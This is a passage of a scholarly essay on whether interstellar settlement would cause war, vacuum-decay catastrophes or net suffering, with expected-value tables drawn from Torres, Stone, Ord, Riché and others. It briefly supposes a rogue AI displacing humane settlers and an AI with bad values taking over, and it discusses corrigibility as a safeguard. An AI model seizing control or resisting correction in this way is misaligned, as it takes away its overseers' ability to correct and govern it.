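The argument leaves out aliens and concerns only humanity's descendants. As Torres summarized it in Nautilus, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Settlers will diverge. Natural selection will change them in their separate environments, and technology that alters bodies and brains will change them much faster. They will also develop their own languages, religions and governments.
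2. Divergence will destroy trust. Settlers will struggle to understand each other's motives, and some may doubt that the others are conscious at all. Each settlement will arm to protect itself, and its neighbors will see the weapons as preparation for an attack.
3. No common government will be able to keep the peace, because its police would arrive decades late. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light years away, and Earth would wait another 20 for news of its arrival.
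4. Deterrence will fail. With so many settlements, a victim may be unable to tell who attacked it, and some weapons could destroy it before it can retaliate.
5. Even peaceful settlements may then strike first out of fear. War will be extremely hard to avoid, so delay is better.

Torres also considers whether settlements could keep the peace without a government, as democracies and trading partners often do on Earth, but argues that distant settlements may not be democratic or trade with each other. Danaher (2018), in *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, reads Torres's argument as showing only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely.

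The political scientist Daniel Deudney also argues against large-scale settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020), but he focuses more on the solar system, where messages take minutes or hours. Gottlieb's *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023) lists six dangers from the book. Torres shares two of them, more violent wars and the divergence of settlers into something like aliens, but fears mainly that nobody could govern the settlers. The other four are totalitarian rule, weaker restraints on dangerous technology, inventions with unforeseen dangers, and worse natural hazards. For example, a machine that can steer asteroids away from Earth can also steer them toward it. Gottlieb replies that spacecraft launched from sites across the solar system would also reach natural threats sooner, so the total risk from asteroids might fall.

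Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, sees settlement as potentially very valuable but warns that it could cause misery even without war. In an example that Gottlieb describes, ten billion people on Earth live about as well as people do now. Two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems because of a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and half a million on Mars suffer from muscle and bone disease and radiation damage. Such inequality could also give the worse-off settlers a motive for war unrelated to how strange they have become.

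### Ćirković's reply

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Torres gives future beings the motives of present ones. Aggression, territoriality and favoritism toward relatives came from natural selection, and Ćirković expects beings that can redesign and copy themselves to leave these traits behind. He accepts that their goals could still conflict, but says Torres must show that such conflicts would lead to war.

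Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating all distances alike. He argues that delays within the solar system are trivial, and that delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. In his view, distance would have the effects Torres describes only across a whole galaxy or beyond.

Torres had imagined weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take at least ten million years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released if all the mass of more than 3,000 suns became energy. This makes such a weapon implausible, but the calculation doesn't apply to more realistic weapons, because an attacker would not need to move any stars. Pulling apart 100 billion planets like Earth would take about 2 × 10⁴³ joules, some 30 million times less, and killing everyone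 on them would take even less.

Ćirković argues that plunder would make little sense because defenders would have a large advantage. Even if settlers had taken 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain unclaimed. A fanatical movement could spread its beliefs by radio using far fewer resources than a fleet would require.

Ćirković's moral objection is that Torres's reasoning would justify repression on Earth. If diversity inevitably leads to war, people would have to suppress it at home too, where enemies are much easier to reach. He blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity, not on diversity. He adds that if settlers always fought, humans who stayed on Earth would be an easy target for alien settlers. The charge of repression is too strong, since Torres recommends delaying settlement, not suppressing diversity. Gottlieb argues more modestly that people will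 probably alter their bodies and minds whether or not they leave Earth. Settlement is therefore responsible only for any danger it adds to the danger from these changes, and distance may even reduce that danger.

### Whether different settlers would want to fight

Beings without aggressive instincts could still go to war. In the bargaining models of Fearon and Powell, two rational sides can fight because each hides its strength or because neither can trust the other's promises, and machines could have both problems. Redesigned beings might not escape natural selection either, since the lineages that settle fastest may end up with the most territory. Ćirković himself relies on selection when he argues that odd values would die out. He says an AI that maximized spaceships would quickly defeat one that maximized paperclips. If he is right, settlers would be less varied than Torres expects, but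 the survivors would be those best at taking resources.

War doesn't require much divergence either. The Māori who conquered the Moriori were closely related to them. Larger differences can help keep the peace, because settlers who want different things have less to fight over and more to trade.

Divergence is most dangerous when settlers develop strong views about how others live. In one of Torres's scenarios, a settlement comes to believe that it should end all suffering by killing everyone who can suffer. Settlers who decided that their neighbors were unconscious might also attack them without remorse. If only one settlement in a hundred held such views, a galaxy with a million settlements would contain 10,000 that did. Some wars would then be likely, but not the general war that Torres fears, because most settlements would have good reason to resist the attackers.

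### Too far to govern, close enough to attack

Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's estimate of how far a government can reach, which is based on the Roman, Mongol, Russian and British empires. By this estimate, a message should take no more than about three months one way, and an army no more than about six. Mars is well within these limits. A message to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, would take about 17 times as long as the limit allows. Longer lives would make a government more patient, as Ćirković suggests, but its police would take just as long to arrive. If a settlement 10 light years away rebelled, the news would take 10 years to reach the capital, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of light speed would take another century to arrive.

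Danaher thinks the same isolation would prevent war. A Hobbesian trap requires scarce resources and a rival who could reach them, but distant colonies would not share resources or have much contact. He asks, "Why should I care about what my neighbours 200 light years away are doing?" He considers a crowded Earth riskier. He also warns that treating every conceivable danger as a reason to act is the kind of thinking that leads people to strike first.

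His example is convincing for settlements 200 light years apart. But if settlers spread from star to star, a colony 200 light years from Earth will probably have other colonies within 10 light years. At that range Millidge finds only a slight advantage for defenders. The dangerous distances therefore begin within a light year or so, where government stops working, and include most neighboring stars. Nobody has worked out where they end. Between galaxies, where defense is much stronger, Danaher is probably right. Empty stars elsewhere would make greed a weaker motive for war but would do little to reduce fear.

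Former colonies would also know each other better than alien civilizations would. Earth would know where each ship had gone, what it carried and how the colony's founders thought. This would make bluffing harder and treaties easier to write, but would also help an attacker choose targets. Ćirković considers a huge technological gap between human factions very unlikely. Even so, a home system with a Dyson swarm would be vastly stronger than a colony that had just landed. If the home system expected the colony to catch up, it might attack while it still had the advantage.

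### Institutions that travel with the settlers

Torres assumes that a government must send its orders from a center, but settlers could take the government with them. An AI that enforces a constitution, as MacAskill proposes, would not need instructions from home. Every settlement could have a copy that acted at once against anyone preparing an attack. Settlements would also have less reason to fear each other, because each would know how its neighbors' institutions worked.

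If such institutions can be built to last, Torres's third step fails, and the second becomes much weaker. Settlers could differ in almost everything and still keep a short list of common prohibitions. But the list would need interpretation. Two settlements 50 light years apart might face a technology the founders never imagined, and their copies of the institution might disagree about whether it counts as a weapon. Exchanging one argument and one reply would take a century.

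Settlers might also tamper with the system, and a neighbor would have to keep trusted inspectors there to verify that they hadn't. Any flaw in the original design would exist in every copy. A law that nobody could change would be the kind of repression that Ćirković and Deudney fear, unless it prohibited very little.

### Disasters that spread without limit

Settlements might destroy each other without a war. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone of Imperial College London argues that a settled galaxy would contain a huge number of independent groups, and that just one could start a disaster that destroys everyone. The group might do this by accident, or on purpose to end suffering it had no other way to stop.

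Stone's clearest example is vacuum decay. In quantum field theory, the fields that fill empty space may be in a state that is only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If something pushed them out of that state, a bubble of lower-energy space would form and grow at nearly the speed of light. It would change the laws of physics inside it and destroy everything it reached, without warning. Spreading out does not protect against this and creates more places where it could start.

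Suppose N settlements can each trigger such a disaster, each does so with probability p, and they act independently. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a million for each settlement, the chance of survival for a million settlements is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%. With ten million settlements, it falls to about one in 22,000. For a million settlements to have a 99% chance of survival, p would have to be about one in 100 million. If p is the chance per century, the settlements would all face the same risk again in the next century.

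Ord combines this danger with the usual argument that spreading out is safer. In his example, each settled world has a 10% chance per century of losing its own civilization, which any surviving world can restore. Each world also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all of them.

| Settled worlds | Chance of losing everything in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
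| 1 million | 63% |

With the invented probabilities, each new world makes civilization safer up to the sixth, and each one after that adds more danger than protection. Different probabilities could change the best number of worlds, but there will be a best number whenever a single world can destroy all the others.

These figures assume that the settlements act independently, which is doubtful if they have common institutions. If all million settlements always made the same choice, the chance that any of them triggers the disaster would be one in a million instead of 63%. Giving every settlement a copy of one well-designed government could therefore make the galaxy much safer. But if that government had a flaw that led it to run a fatal experiment, having a million copies would not help.

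All settlements also live under the same physics, so if technology cannot trigger vacuum decay, no number of reckless groups will. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) wrote to 105 researchers with relevant expertise, and 20 replied. On average, they gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum is metastable. Asked how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable, eleven answered 0% and five answered 90% or more. The paper gives the average as 18.8%, but the individual answers it describes imply at least 25%.

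Some of those who answered 0% argued that the extreme heat of the early universe, or natural events since then, would already have triggered the decay if anything could. Those near 100% argued that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything that physics allows. Neither argument is decisive, because a machine might create conditions that have never occurred in nature, and a physically possible process might need more energy or precision than any civilization could manage. Stone and colleagues stress that the answers have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned physics facilities.

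Multiplying the survey's two averages gives a very rough 10% chance that technology could trigger vacuum decay. If it could, and each of a million settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, the chance that none did would be about 37%. The overall chance of survival would then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 94%. Even with unlimited settlements, it would not fall below 90%, the chance that technology cannot trigger vacuum decay at all. Stone acknowledges that the argument depends on such disasters being possible, but answers that vacuum decay is only one of several candidates and that more than half of them may still be unknown.

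The other candidates are less clearly unstoppable. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone guesses there is a 20% chance that it is real, and an advanced civilization might be able to contain it. Self-replicating weapons are certainly possible, but Stone's fear of them depends on a belief that attackers will always win in the end. Millidge's analysis suggests that defenders have the advantage, at least between galaxies. Cosmic expansion would also keep any disaster that travels no faster than light from reaching the most distant galaxies.

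### Agreeing on rules before departure

Stone concludes that a system of government would have to spread with the settlers or ahead of them. It would need to recognize every route to such a disaster, detect anyone following one, and have the power to stop them. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow or avoid. Stone admits that this sounds authoritarian, and that a being with this knowledge and power would resemble God.

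One reader replied that humanity will almost certainly build superintelligent AI before it has an interstellar civilization, and that the AI could then govern everything the settlers do. Stone answered that the first mission matters more than the finished civilization, because it could start an expansion that continues by itself, and it might leave before such an AI exists. A later, faster ship could probably catch up. A ship that travels at 1% of light speed takes 1,000 years to reach a star 10 light years away, and one that leaves 500 years later at 10% of light speed arrives 400 years before it. But the settlers on the first ship might refuse the rules that the second ship brought.

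Some proposals would limit what settlers can do. Ord suggests a common constitution that would forbid settlements to attack each other, build advanced weapons for such attacks or seize territory improperly. He also suggests settlements that could not cause a galaxy-wide disaster, which might be unpeopled and only collect energy, or might house people who live with simple technology or in virtual worlds with no control over the machines outside. Stone has considered limiting each settlement to fewer resources than it would need to cause a disaster. That would work only if somebody knew the threshold and could stop settlements from pooling resources.

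Any such rule needs somebody who can impose it on every departing ship. Stone divides the competition for humanity's future into three stages: first for control of the Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines, then for the sun's energy, through a Dyson swarm, and finally for the galaxy. Whoever controlled most of the sun's output could stop rivals from leaving, for instance by interfering with the lasers that push their ships. Stone therefore guesses that the first stage will determine about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third almost nothing.

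These numbers are guesses, and they depend on rivals being unable to catch up with whoever starts first. If one group won, war among the settlements would be less likely, but everyone would live under that group's rules. If nobody won, the settlers might leave as rivals. Stone wants to avoid both outcomes through a worldwide agreement on humanity's goals before interstellar settlement begins.

Waiting would allow time for such an agreement. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt argues in *The Case Against the Stars* (2026) that nobody should start an effectively irreversible expansion until people have demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. He would apply this to self-replicating probes, colonies that can found further colonies, and microbes sent to seed life on other worlds. Even a million years of delay would lose very few of the reachable galaxies, unless somebody else claimed them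 first. But making everyone wait would be hard. Once launching a probe becomes cheap, a single group could refuse to wait and expand on its own terms. Stopping it might require the kind of powerful government that the delay was meant to give people time to design.

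## How conflict changes the expected value of humanity's expansion

Humanity's descendants could fill many galaxies with happy lives and still leave the universe worse off. They might displace a civilization that would have done more good, or get into conflicts that cause enough suffering to outweigh their happiness. The value of expansion therefore depends on what would happen to the same space without it.

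### Comparing the two futures

Suppose humanity could settle a region of space. Let H be the value, per unit of resources, of what humanity would do there. Let A be the value of what a replacement civilization would do there, meaning one that uses resources humanity leaves unclaimed, and p the chance that such a civilization would eventually come. Let C be the harm from conflicts that would happen only because humanity was there. Expansion then adds

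H − pA − C

per unit of resources. If replacement civilizations would fight each other over the region, that harm belongs in A and not in C.

In a hypothetical example, a unit of space is worth 1 if humans use it and 0.5 if others do, and there is a 50% chance that others would take it if humans didn't. The expected value without human expansion is therefore 0.25 per unit, so expansion without conflict adds 0.75.

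A war that only destroys cannot push the value of humanity's own share below zero. If it ruined 60% of the region, human use would be worth 0.4 and expansion would still add 0.15 to the total. If it ruined the whole region, humanity's share would be worth zero and expansion would lower the total by 0.25, because others might have used the region well. The loss can exceed 0.25 only if conflict creates suffering or harms others who would have flourished. If the war also ruined a region of equal size that a neighbor was using at a value of 0.5 per unit, the loss would be 0.75.

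### How much suffering would cancel the benefit

Executed threats can do more damage than destruction because they create suffering on purpose. Suppose a share t of the region goes into carrying out threats that nobody would have made without humanity, and each unit used that way does w times as much bad as a unit of good human use does good. In the example, expansion then adds

(1 − t) − wt − 0.25

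which reaches zero when t = 0.75/(1 + w). The last column of the table shows how the threshold changes if others would be 90% likely to take the space and would use it 90% as well as humanity.

| Weight of bads relative to goods (w) | Break-even share, original example | Break-even share, likely and nearly equal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.74% | 0.19% |
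| 1,000 | 0.075% | 0.019% |

In the original example, if harm is as easy to produce as benefit and counts equally, expansion is harmful only if threats consume more than a third of the region. If a unit of harm is a hundred times as bad as a unit of benefit is good, less than 1% is enough. Less conflict is needed to make expansion harmful if the civilization likely to take humanity's place is better, because humanity then has less to add.

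A threatener would probably use its own resources for threats instead of humanity's. In the original example, that raises the break-even share for equal weights from 37.5% to 50% of the region, but hardly changes it for a weight of 100. Replacement civilizations might also threaten each other, which requires a larger correction. If they used the same share of the region for threats, the break-even share at a weight of 100 would double to about 1.5%, because keeping humanity out would no longer prevent all of the harm.

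### Who else would take the space

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché (2025) considers the possibility that if humanity did not expand, other civilizations would claim most of the space it would have claimed and use it about as well. In that case, humanity's expansion would make little difference, and people who want a good future should care more about how humanity would use space than about whether it expands into it.

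Writing for Forethought, MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilization in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, aliens would have around a 50% chance of settling this part of space. The chance that humanity is replaced is 75% if both chances are 50%. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than if the space stayed empty, assuming the replacements are as good as humanity. MacAskill gives this reduction as an example.

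The value of expansion depends on whether the alternative is staying home or extinction. If humanity survived but stayed home, it would probably keep any other species on Earth from building a starfaring civilization. Only aliens could then expand in its place, so p would be closer to 50%. In the original example, expansion adds 0.75 compared with staying home but only 0.625 compared with extinction.

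Estimates of p vary widely. Riché quotes a 2023 exchange in which MacAskill wrote that one could reasonably put both chances at 90%, which would make replacement 99% likely. Ord replied that humanity is more likely to be alone in the affectable universe. Finnveden's anthropic analysis falls between them, implying that others would eventually reach about 70% of the space that humanity would have reached first.

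Riché's own best guess is at least 84%, or 64% on more conservative assumptions, but it depends on treating our choices as evidence about what our exact copies elsewhere will choose. A crowded universe contains far more copies of us than an empty one, so our choices would be evidence about far more decisions there, and Riché gives extra weight to the possibility that the universe is crowded. Similar reasoning can also lower p, because humanity staying home would be some evidence that similar civilizations will too, though Tomasik thinks this effect is probably weak.

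Replacements would also arrive late. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) suggest lowering p, the chance of replacement, to allow for the space that later settlers can no longer reach. By Ord's figures, a billion-year delay loses about 20% of the reachable galaxies, so a 50% chance of replacement would count as about 40%.

In reply to a reader, Riché agreed that, on present evidence, replacement reduces the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. The remaining value would still be astronomical, but the reduction could matter to someone deciding whether to work on survival or on making the future better. An essay from the Sentience Institute points out that prioritizing extinction prevention also assumes that human survival and settlement would be highly positive.

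### Whether humanity would use it better

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are cautiously optimistic about what humanity would do with space. They expect future people to have powerful tools and to want either what we would want after careful reflection or things we consider neutral. Very few possible values are the exact opposite of ours, so future people will probably put far more resources into creating happy minds than miserable ones. They conclude that expansion has negative expected value only on views that give fairly strong priority to preventing bad things.

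This argument doesn't fully account for conflict, because an extortionist doesn't need to hold opposite values. A civilization indifferent to suffering would have a reason to create it if humanity would make concessions to prevent it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention blackmail in a footnote and expect it to use few resources, since uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. But rational civilizations can end up in conflicts that all of them would prefer to avoid, and the break-even table shows that even a few resources used this way may be enough to offset the benefits of expansion.

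Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilizations to do worse by our standards, because our considered values probably depend on human culture and the structure of human brains. Several people who read a draft disagreed, saying they expected their own considered values not to depend on anything specifically human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also show that the prospect of replacement affects optimists and pessimists differently. The table applies their formula to an invented case. In it, other civilizations have a 50% chance of taking the space, and they create half as much good and bad in total as humanity would, with half the ratio of good to bad.

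| View of human expansion | Good and bad from humanity | Net value of human expansion | Net value if others expand | Human expansion compared with leaving the space open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 40 and 60 | −20 | −25 | −7.5 |
| Mild optimist | 60 and 40 | +20 | −7.1 | +23.6 |
| Strong optimist | 80 and 20 | +60 | +16.7 | +51.7 |

The pessimist objects less strongly to expansion, because leaving the space open could also turn out badly. The mild optimist favors expansion more strongly, and the strong optimist slightly less strongly. None of them changes sides here, but the pessimist would favor expansion if the chance of replacement were above 80%.

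In a 2021 reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, DiGiovanni gave a general condition for such a switch. If human expansion would be bad, it is still better than the alternative only if humanity's replacement would be more than 1/p times as bad, where p is the probability of replacement. With a 50% chance of replacement, others would have to be more than twice as bad as humanity. DiGiovanni doubts that the evidence supports such a large difference. In a passage that Riché quotes, DiGiovanni notes that humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and some animals, but have also built factory farms, committed genocide and shown more planned aggression than other primates. Humanity is also the only species of its kind that anyone can study.

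DiGiovanni adds that good futures may be harder to create than bad ones. If a very good life requires happiness, friendship, knowledge and freedom together, a civilization can easily fail to provide one of them, whereas intense pain is bad on its own. A future that fell short of the ideal might then contain plenty of suffering and little of great value, even if nobody wished anyone harm.

Riché lists further arguments in both directions without endorsing them. We may know too little to predict how humanity would differ from alien civilizations, and every civilization that reaches the stars may have passed through similar selection. On the other hand, humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals, and our descendants are more likely than aliens to share our particular values. They might also be more likely to create minds that can feel as we do, which could mean more happiness,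 more suffering or both.

Jim Buhler argues that competition would tend to make the most successful expanders alike in caring little about suffering, whether they were human or alien. Settlers who worry about suffering have to spend time and resources avoiding it, while settlers who care only about creating good things can press ahead. Careful settlers could claim space first and decide later how to use it. Buhler answers that some precautions can't wait, because a civilization has to prepare for conflict before it meets anyone, and suffering could occur in the machines that do the settling.

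How much this matters depends on how strong the competition is. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite Carl Shulman's argument that settlers who want to create value would expand only very slightly more slowly than settlers who want only to expand. Selection would also be weak if probes flew straight to their destinations instead of hopping from star to star. But if Buhler is right, a humanity that has expanded far may have lost the compassion that made its expansion seem better than the alternative.

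### Expanding to rescue others

Even someone who cares only about reducing suffering might want humanity to expand if space already contains a great deal of suffering. The philosopher David Pearce calls missions to relieve it "cosmic rescue missions".

Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimated how much missions to relieve existing harm could achieve. They guessed that there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about on reflection, and that future people would then put a quarter of their altruistic resources into relieving harm. They also assumed that people would devote 40 times as many resources to goals we would share as to goals opposed to ours, and that a unit of resources could relieve as much harm as it could create. In expectation, about 5% of the resources devoted to either kind of goal would relieve existing harm and 2.5% would create new harm,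 so expansion would relieve more harm than it created. They call this an upper bound, because there may not be enough existing harm to use up a quarter of the altruistic resources.

DiGiovanni considers the ratio of 40 to 1 far too optimistic and would accept 10 to 1 at most. At 10 to 1, about 9% of the resources go to new harm and 4.5% to relief, which reverses the result. The two are equal at 20 to 1. The estimate also leaves out extortion. Even at 40 to 1, the benefit of rescue would disappear if threats created about as much harm as people with opposed goals did.

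Tomasik doubts there is much to rescue. No one has found extraterrestrial life, and if it exists, most of it may be bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want humanity to leave alien habitats alone. People might also spread wild animals to more planets than now have life.

Tomasik's main objection is that a spacefaring civilization could use most of its star's light to run computers, some of which might contain minds that suffer, while life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of that light. A Dyson swarm around a sunlike star would collect about two billion times as much energy as reaches an Earth-like planet. If its computers caused only a billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the planet's wildlife, the swarm would still create twice as much suffering as would be removed by ending all suffering among that wildlife. This is a strong objection to justifying large-scale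 settlement as a rescue, but it doesn't apply to a mission that builds little beyond what it needs to relieve suffering.

A rescue could also start a war, because if the victims belong to another civilization, that civilization may see the mission as an invasion, even if its purpose is kind. Tomasik suggests that humanity might instead persuade aliens to run their simulations more humanely. This would be safer than a rescue and would require contact but little territory. In a chapter of *The Case Against the Stars* on the rescue argument, Peppiatt rejects the view that humanity could robustly relieve the suffering of extraterrestrial organisms by settling space.

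### Expanding to keep out worse settlers

Another argument for expansion is that humanity should claim space before a crueler civilization does. Tomasik tests it with a simple calculation that counts only suffering. Suppose humane settlers would cause half a unit of suffering where aliens would cause one. Humanity should then expand if the chance that aliens would otherwise settle that space is above 50%.

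But people with humane values might not stay in control of the expansion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that competition or a rogue AI would displace them, and that the resulting settlers would be as bad as aliens. Human-launched expansion would then cause 0.75 units of suffering on average, and would be better only if the chance of alien settlement exceeded 75%. Tomasik thinks it would be hard to justify that much confidence, and MacAskill puts the chance at only 50%.

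Conflict raises the threshold further. If humanity's presence added c units of suffering from war and threats, the chance of alien settlement would have to exceed 0.75 + c. The threshold is 85% if c is 0.1, and no probability is high enough if c is 0.25 or more. Tomasik makes the same point in general terms, warning that more agents competing for the same space could be dangerous.

Whether humanity's expansion would add conflict depends on who else would settle the region. If two civilizations would otherwise meet there, a human territory between them replaces one border with two. If only one would have come, humanity's presence creates a border. If none would have come, humanity's expansion would not prevent any suffering by keeping others out, but human settlements could still fight each other.

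The expected value of expansion also depends on humanity's values, not only its borders. A humanity that cared about suffering would attract threats to cause it, which would be pointless against indifferent civilizations. It could also use its galaxies to compensate indifferent neighbors for avoiding suffering that they would otherwise cause as a by-product. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention these gains from trade alongside blackmail. Nobody has produced a good estimate of which effect would be larger, though this could determine whether a compassionate civilization improves its neighborhood or makes it more dangerous.

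### How the answer depends on moral views

People who agree on every fact about expansion can still disagree about whether it is good. In another invented example, human expansion would create 100 units of good and 3 units of suffering, including 1 from conflict. If humanity stayed home, there would be a 50% chance that other civilizations would come and create 50 units of good and 4 of suffering. The table shows what expansion adds on four moral views, and what it would add if every amount were ten times larger.

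| Moral view | Original scale | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian: good minus suffering | +74 | +740 |
| Only suffering counts | −1 | −10 |
| Good counts up to a limit of 10, suffering has no limit | +4 | −5 |
| Good minus suffering counts up to a limit of 10 | +5 | +5 |

A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering of equal intensity, would strongly favor expansion here, but the view doesn't guarantee that conclusion, because suffering might take fewer resources to produce than happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure in animals, since an animal whose pleasure never faded might never stop eating. Designed minds wouldn't have to share this imbalance. For a classical utilitarian, the weight w therefore depends mainly on what minds are like and how many resources they take to run.

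If only suffering counts, expansion and staying home would be equally bad in this example without the unit of suffering from conflict. That unit makes expansion worse unless the chance of replacement exceeds 75%. Less extreme suffering-focused views also give weight to happiness, so they can favor expansion if it causes little enough suffering.

DiGiovanni defends strong suffering-focused views by arguing that classical utilitarianism has an implication many people find unacceptable. For any world of perfectly happy people, classical utilitarianism implies that some other world would be better even though a vast number of people there live in agony, as long as it also contains enough lives that are barely worth living. DiGiovanni acknowledges that strong suffering-focused views also have unwelcome implications. They can rank a mediocre world above a near-perfect one that carries a minute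 risk of extreme suffering.

Bounded views put a limit on how good the world can be. If they put no limit on the badness of suffering, expansion may be worthwhile at a modest scale and harmful at a large one. If the limit applies to good minus suffering, making a future larger adds nothing once it has reached the limit. Humanity also can't add more good if distant civilizations have already created enough to reach the limit, but it may still add suffering.

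Moral uncertainty makes the comparison harder, because there is no common unit for weighing a classical utilitarian's +74 against a suffering-focused −1. Someone who takes both views seriously can reach either conclusion, depending on how they weigh the two.

### Acting on a negative judgment

Someone can think expansion would do more harm than good without thinking anyone should try to prevent it. Tomasik gives about a 70% probability that human expansion would cause more suffering than it reduces, yet recommends a compromise in which its supporters settle space but give more weight to preventing suffering. Stopping everyone would require extreme measures, and those who kept developing the technology would eventually hold most of the power. If opposition had a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering from expansion, and a compromise had a 50% chance of preventing a fifth of it, the compromise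 would prevent ten times as much on average.

DiGiovanni doubts that preventing extinction is robustly good but firmly rejects trying to cause it. An attempt would discredit the goal of reducing suffering and would be deeply uncooperative toward people with other values. It could also cause lesser catastrophes whose survivors might build a crueler civilization. DiGiovanni prefers to work directly on reducing the risk of extreme suffering.

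Delay is a more moderate form of prevention. Peppiatt argues that nobody should take an action now if it is effectively irreversible, carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophic harm, can't yet be reliably kept from causing that harm, and can be postponed without giving up comparable benefits. Peppiatt thinks interstellar settlement meets all four conditions, but exempts activity within the solar system, which Peppiatt considers easier to govern.

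The last condition is open to dispute because a rival could claim the space during a delay. In Hanson and colleagues' model, neighbors typically start hundreds of millions of light years apart, so humanity would lose very little space to them by waiting a few thousand or even a million years. The condition fails if the delay lasts so long that others take most of what humanity could have reached, so the argument does not support a permanent ban.

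Waiting also helps only if the people who eventually decide are wiser or better informed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find the value of leaving the choice to future generations fairly small, because those most likely to call off a harmful expansion would probably have expanded fairly humanely anyway, while indifferent or malicious rulers would go ahead regardless. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković accepts that suffering risks belong in any discussion of humanity's future in space, but warns that taking skeptical arguments too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing there.

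Preventing expansion only when it would go badly may be easier to agree on. Riché suggests giving early AI systems a preference against settling space. People could remove it later if the systems were corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. If an AI with bad values took over, this preference might keep it in the solar system. But developers who had failed to give an AI good values might also fail to give it this preference.

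Making expansion more cooperative could appeal both to people who favor expansion and to people who consider it harmful. Suppose that, in the example from the beginning of the section, harm has a weight of 100 and executed threats take up 1% of the region. Expansion then adds −0.26, so preventing it would be worth 0.26. Halving the threats would be worth 0.505 and would turn expansion into a net benefit of 0.245. For someone who considers expansion harmful, making it safer would therefore be worth nearly twice as much as preventing it. If threats took up more than about 1.5% of the region, preventing expansion would be worth more than halving the threats, provided prevention had a comparable chance of success.

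Settlers could reduce the danger by leaving home with ways to make threats less harmful and with treaties their neighbors can verify. Some of this work might also help humanity survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that efforts to prevent extinction often promote peace and coordination, so even people who disagree about the value of survival may have reasons to support these efforts.
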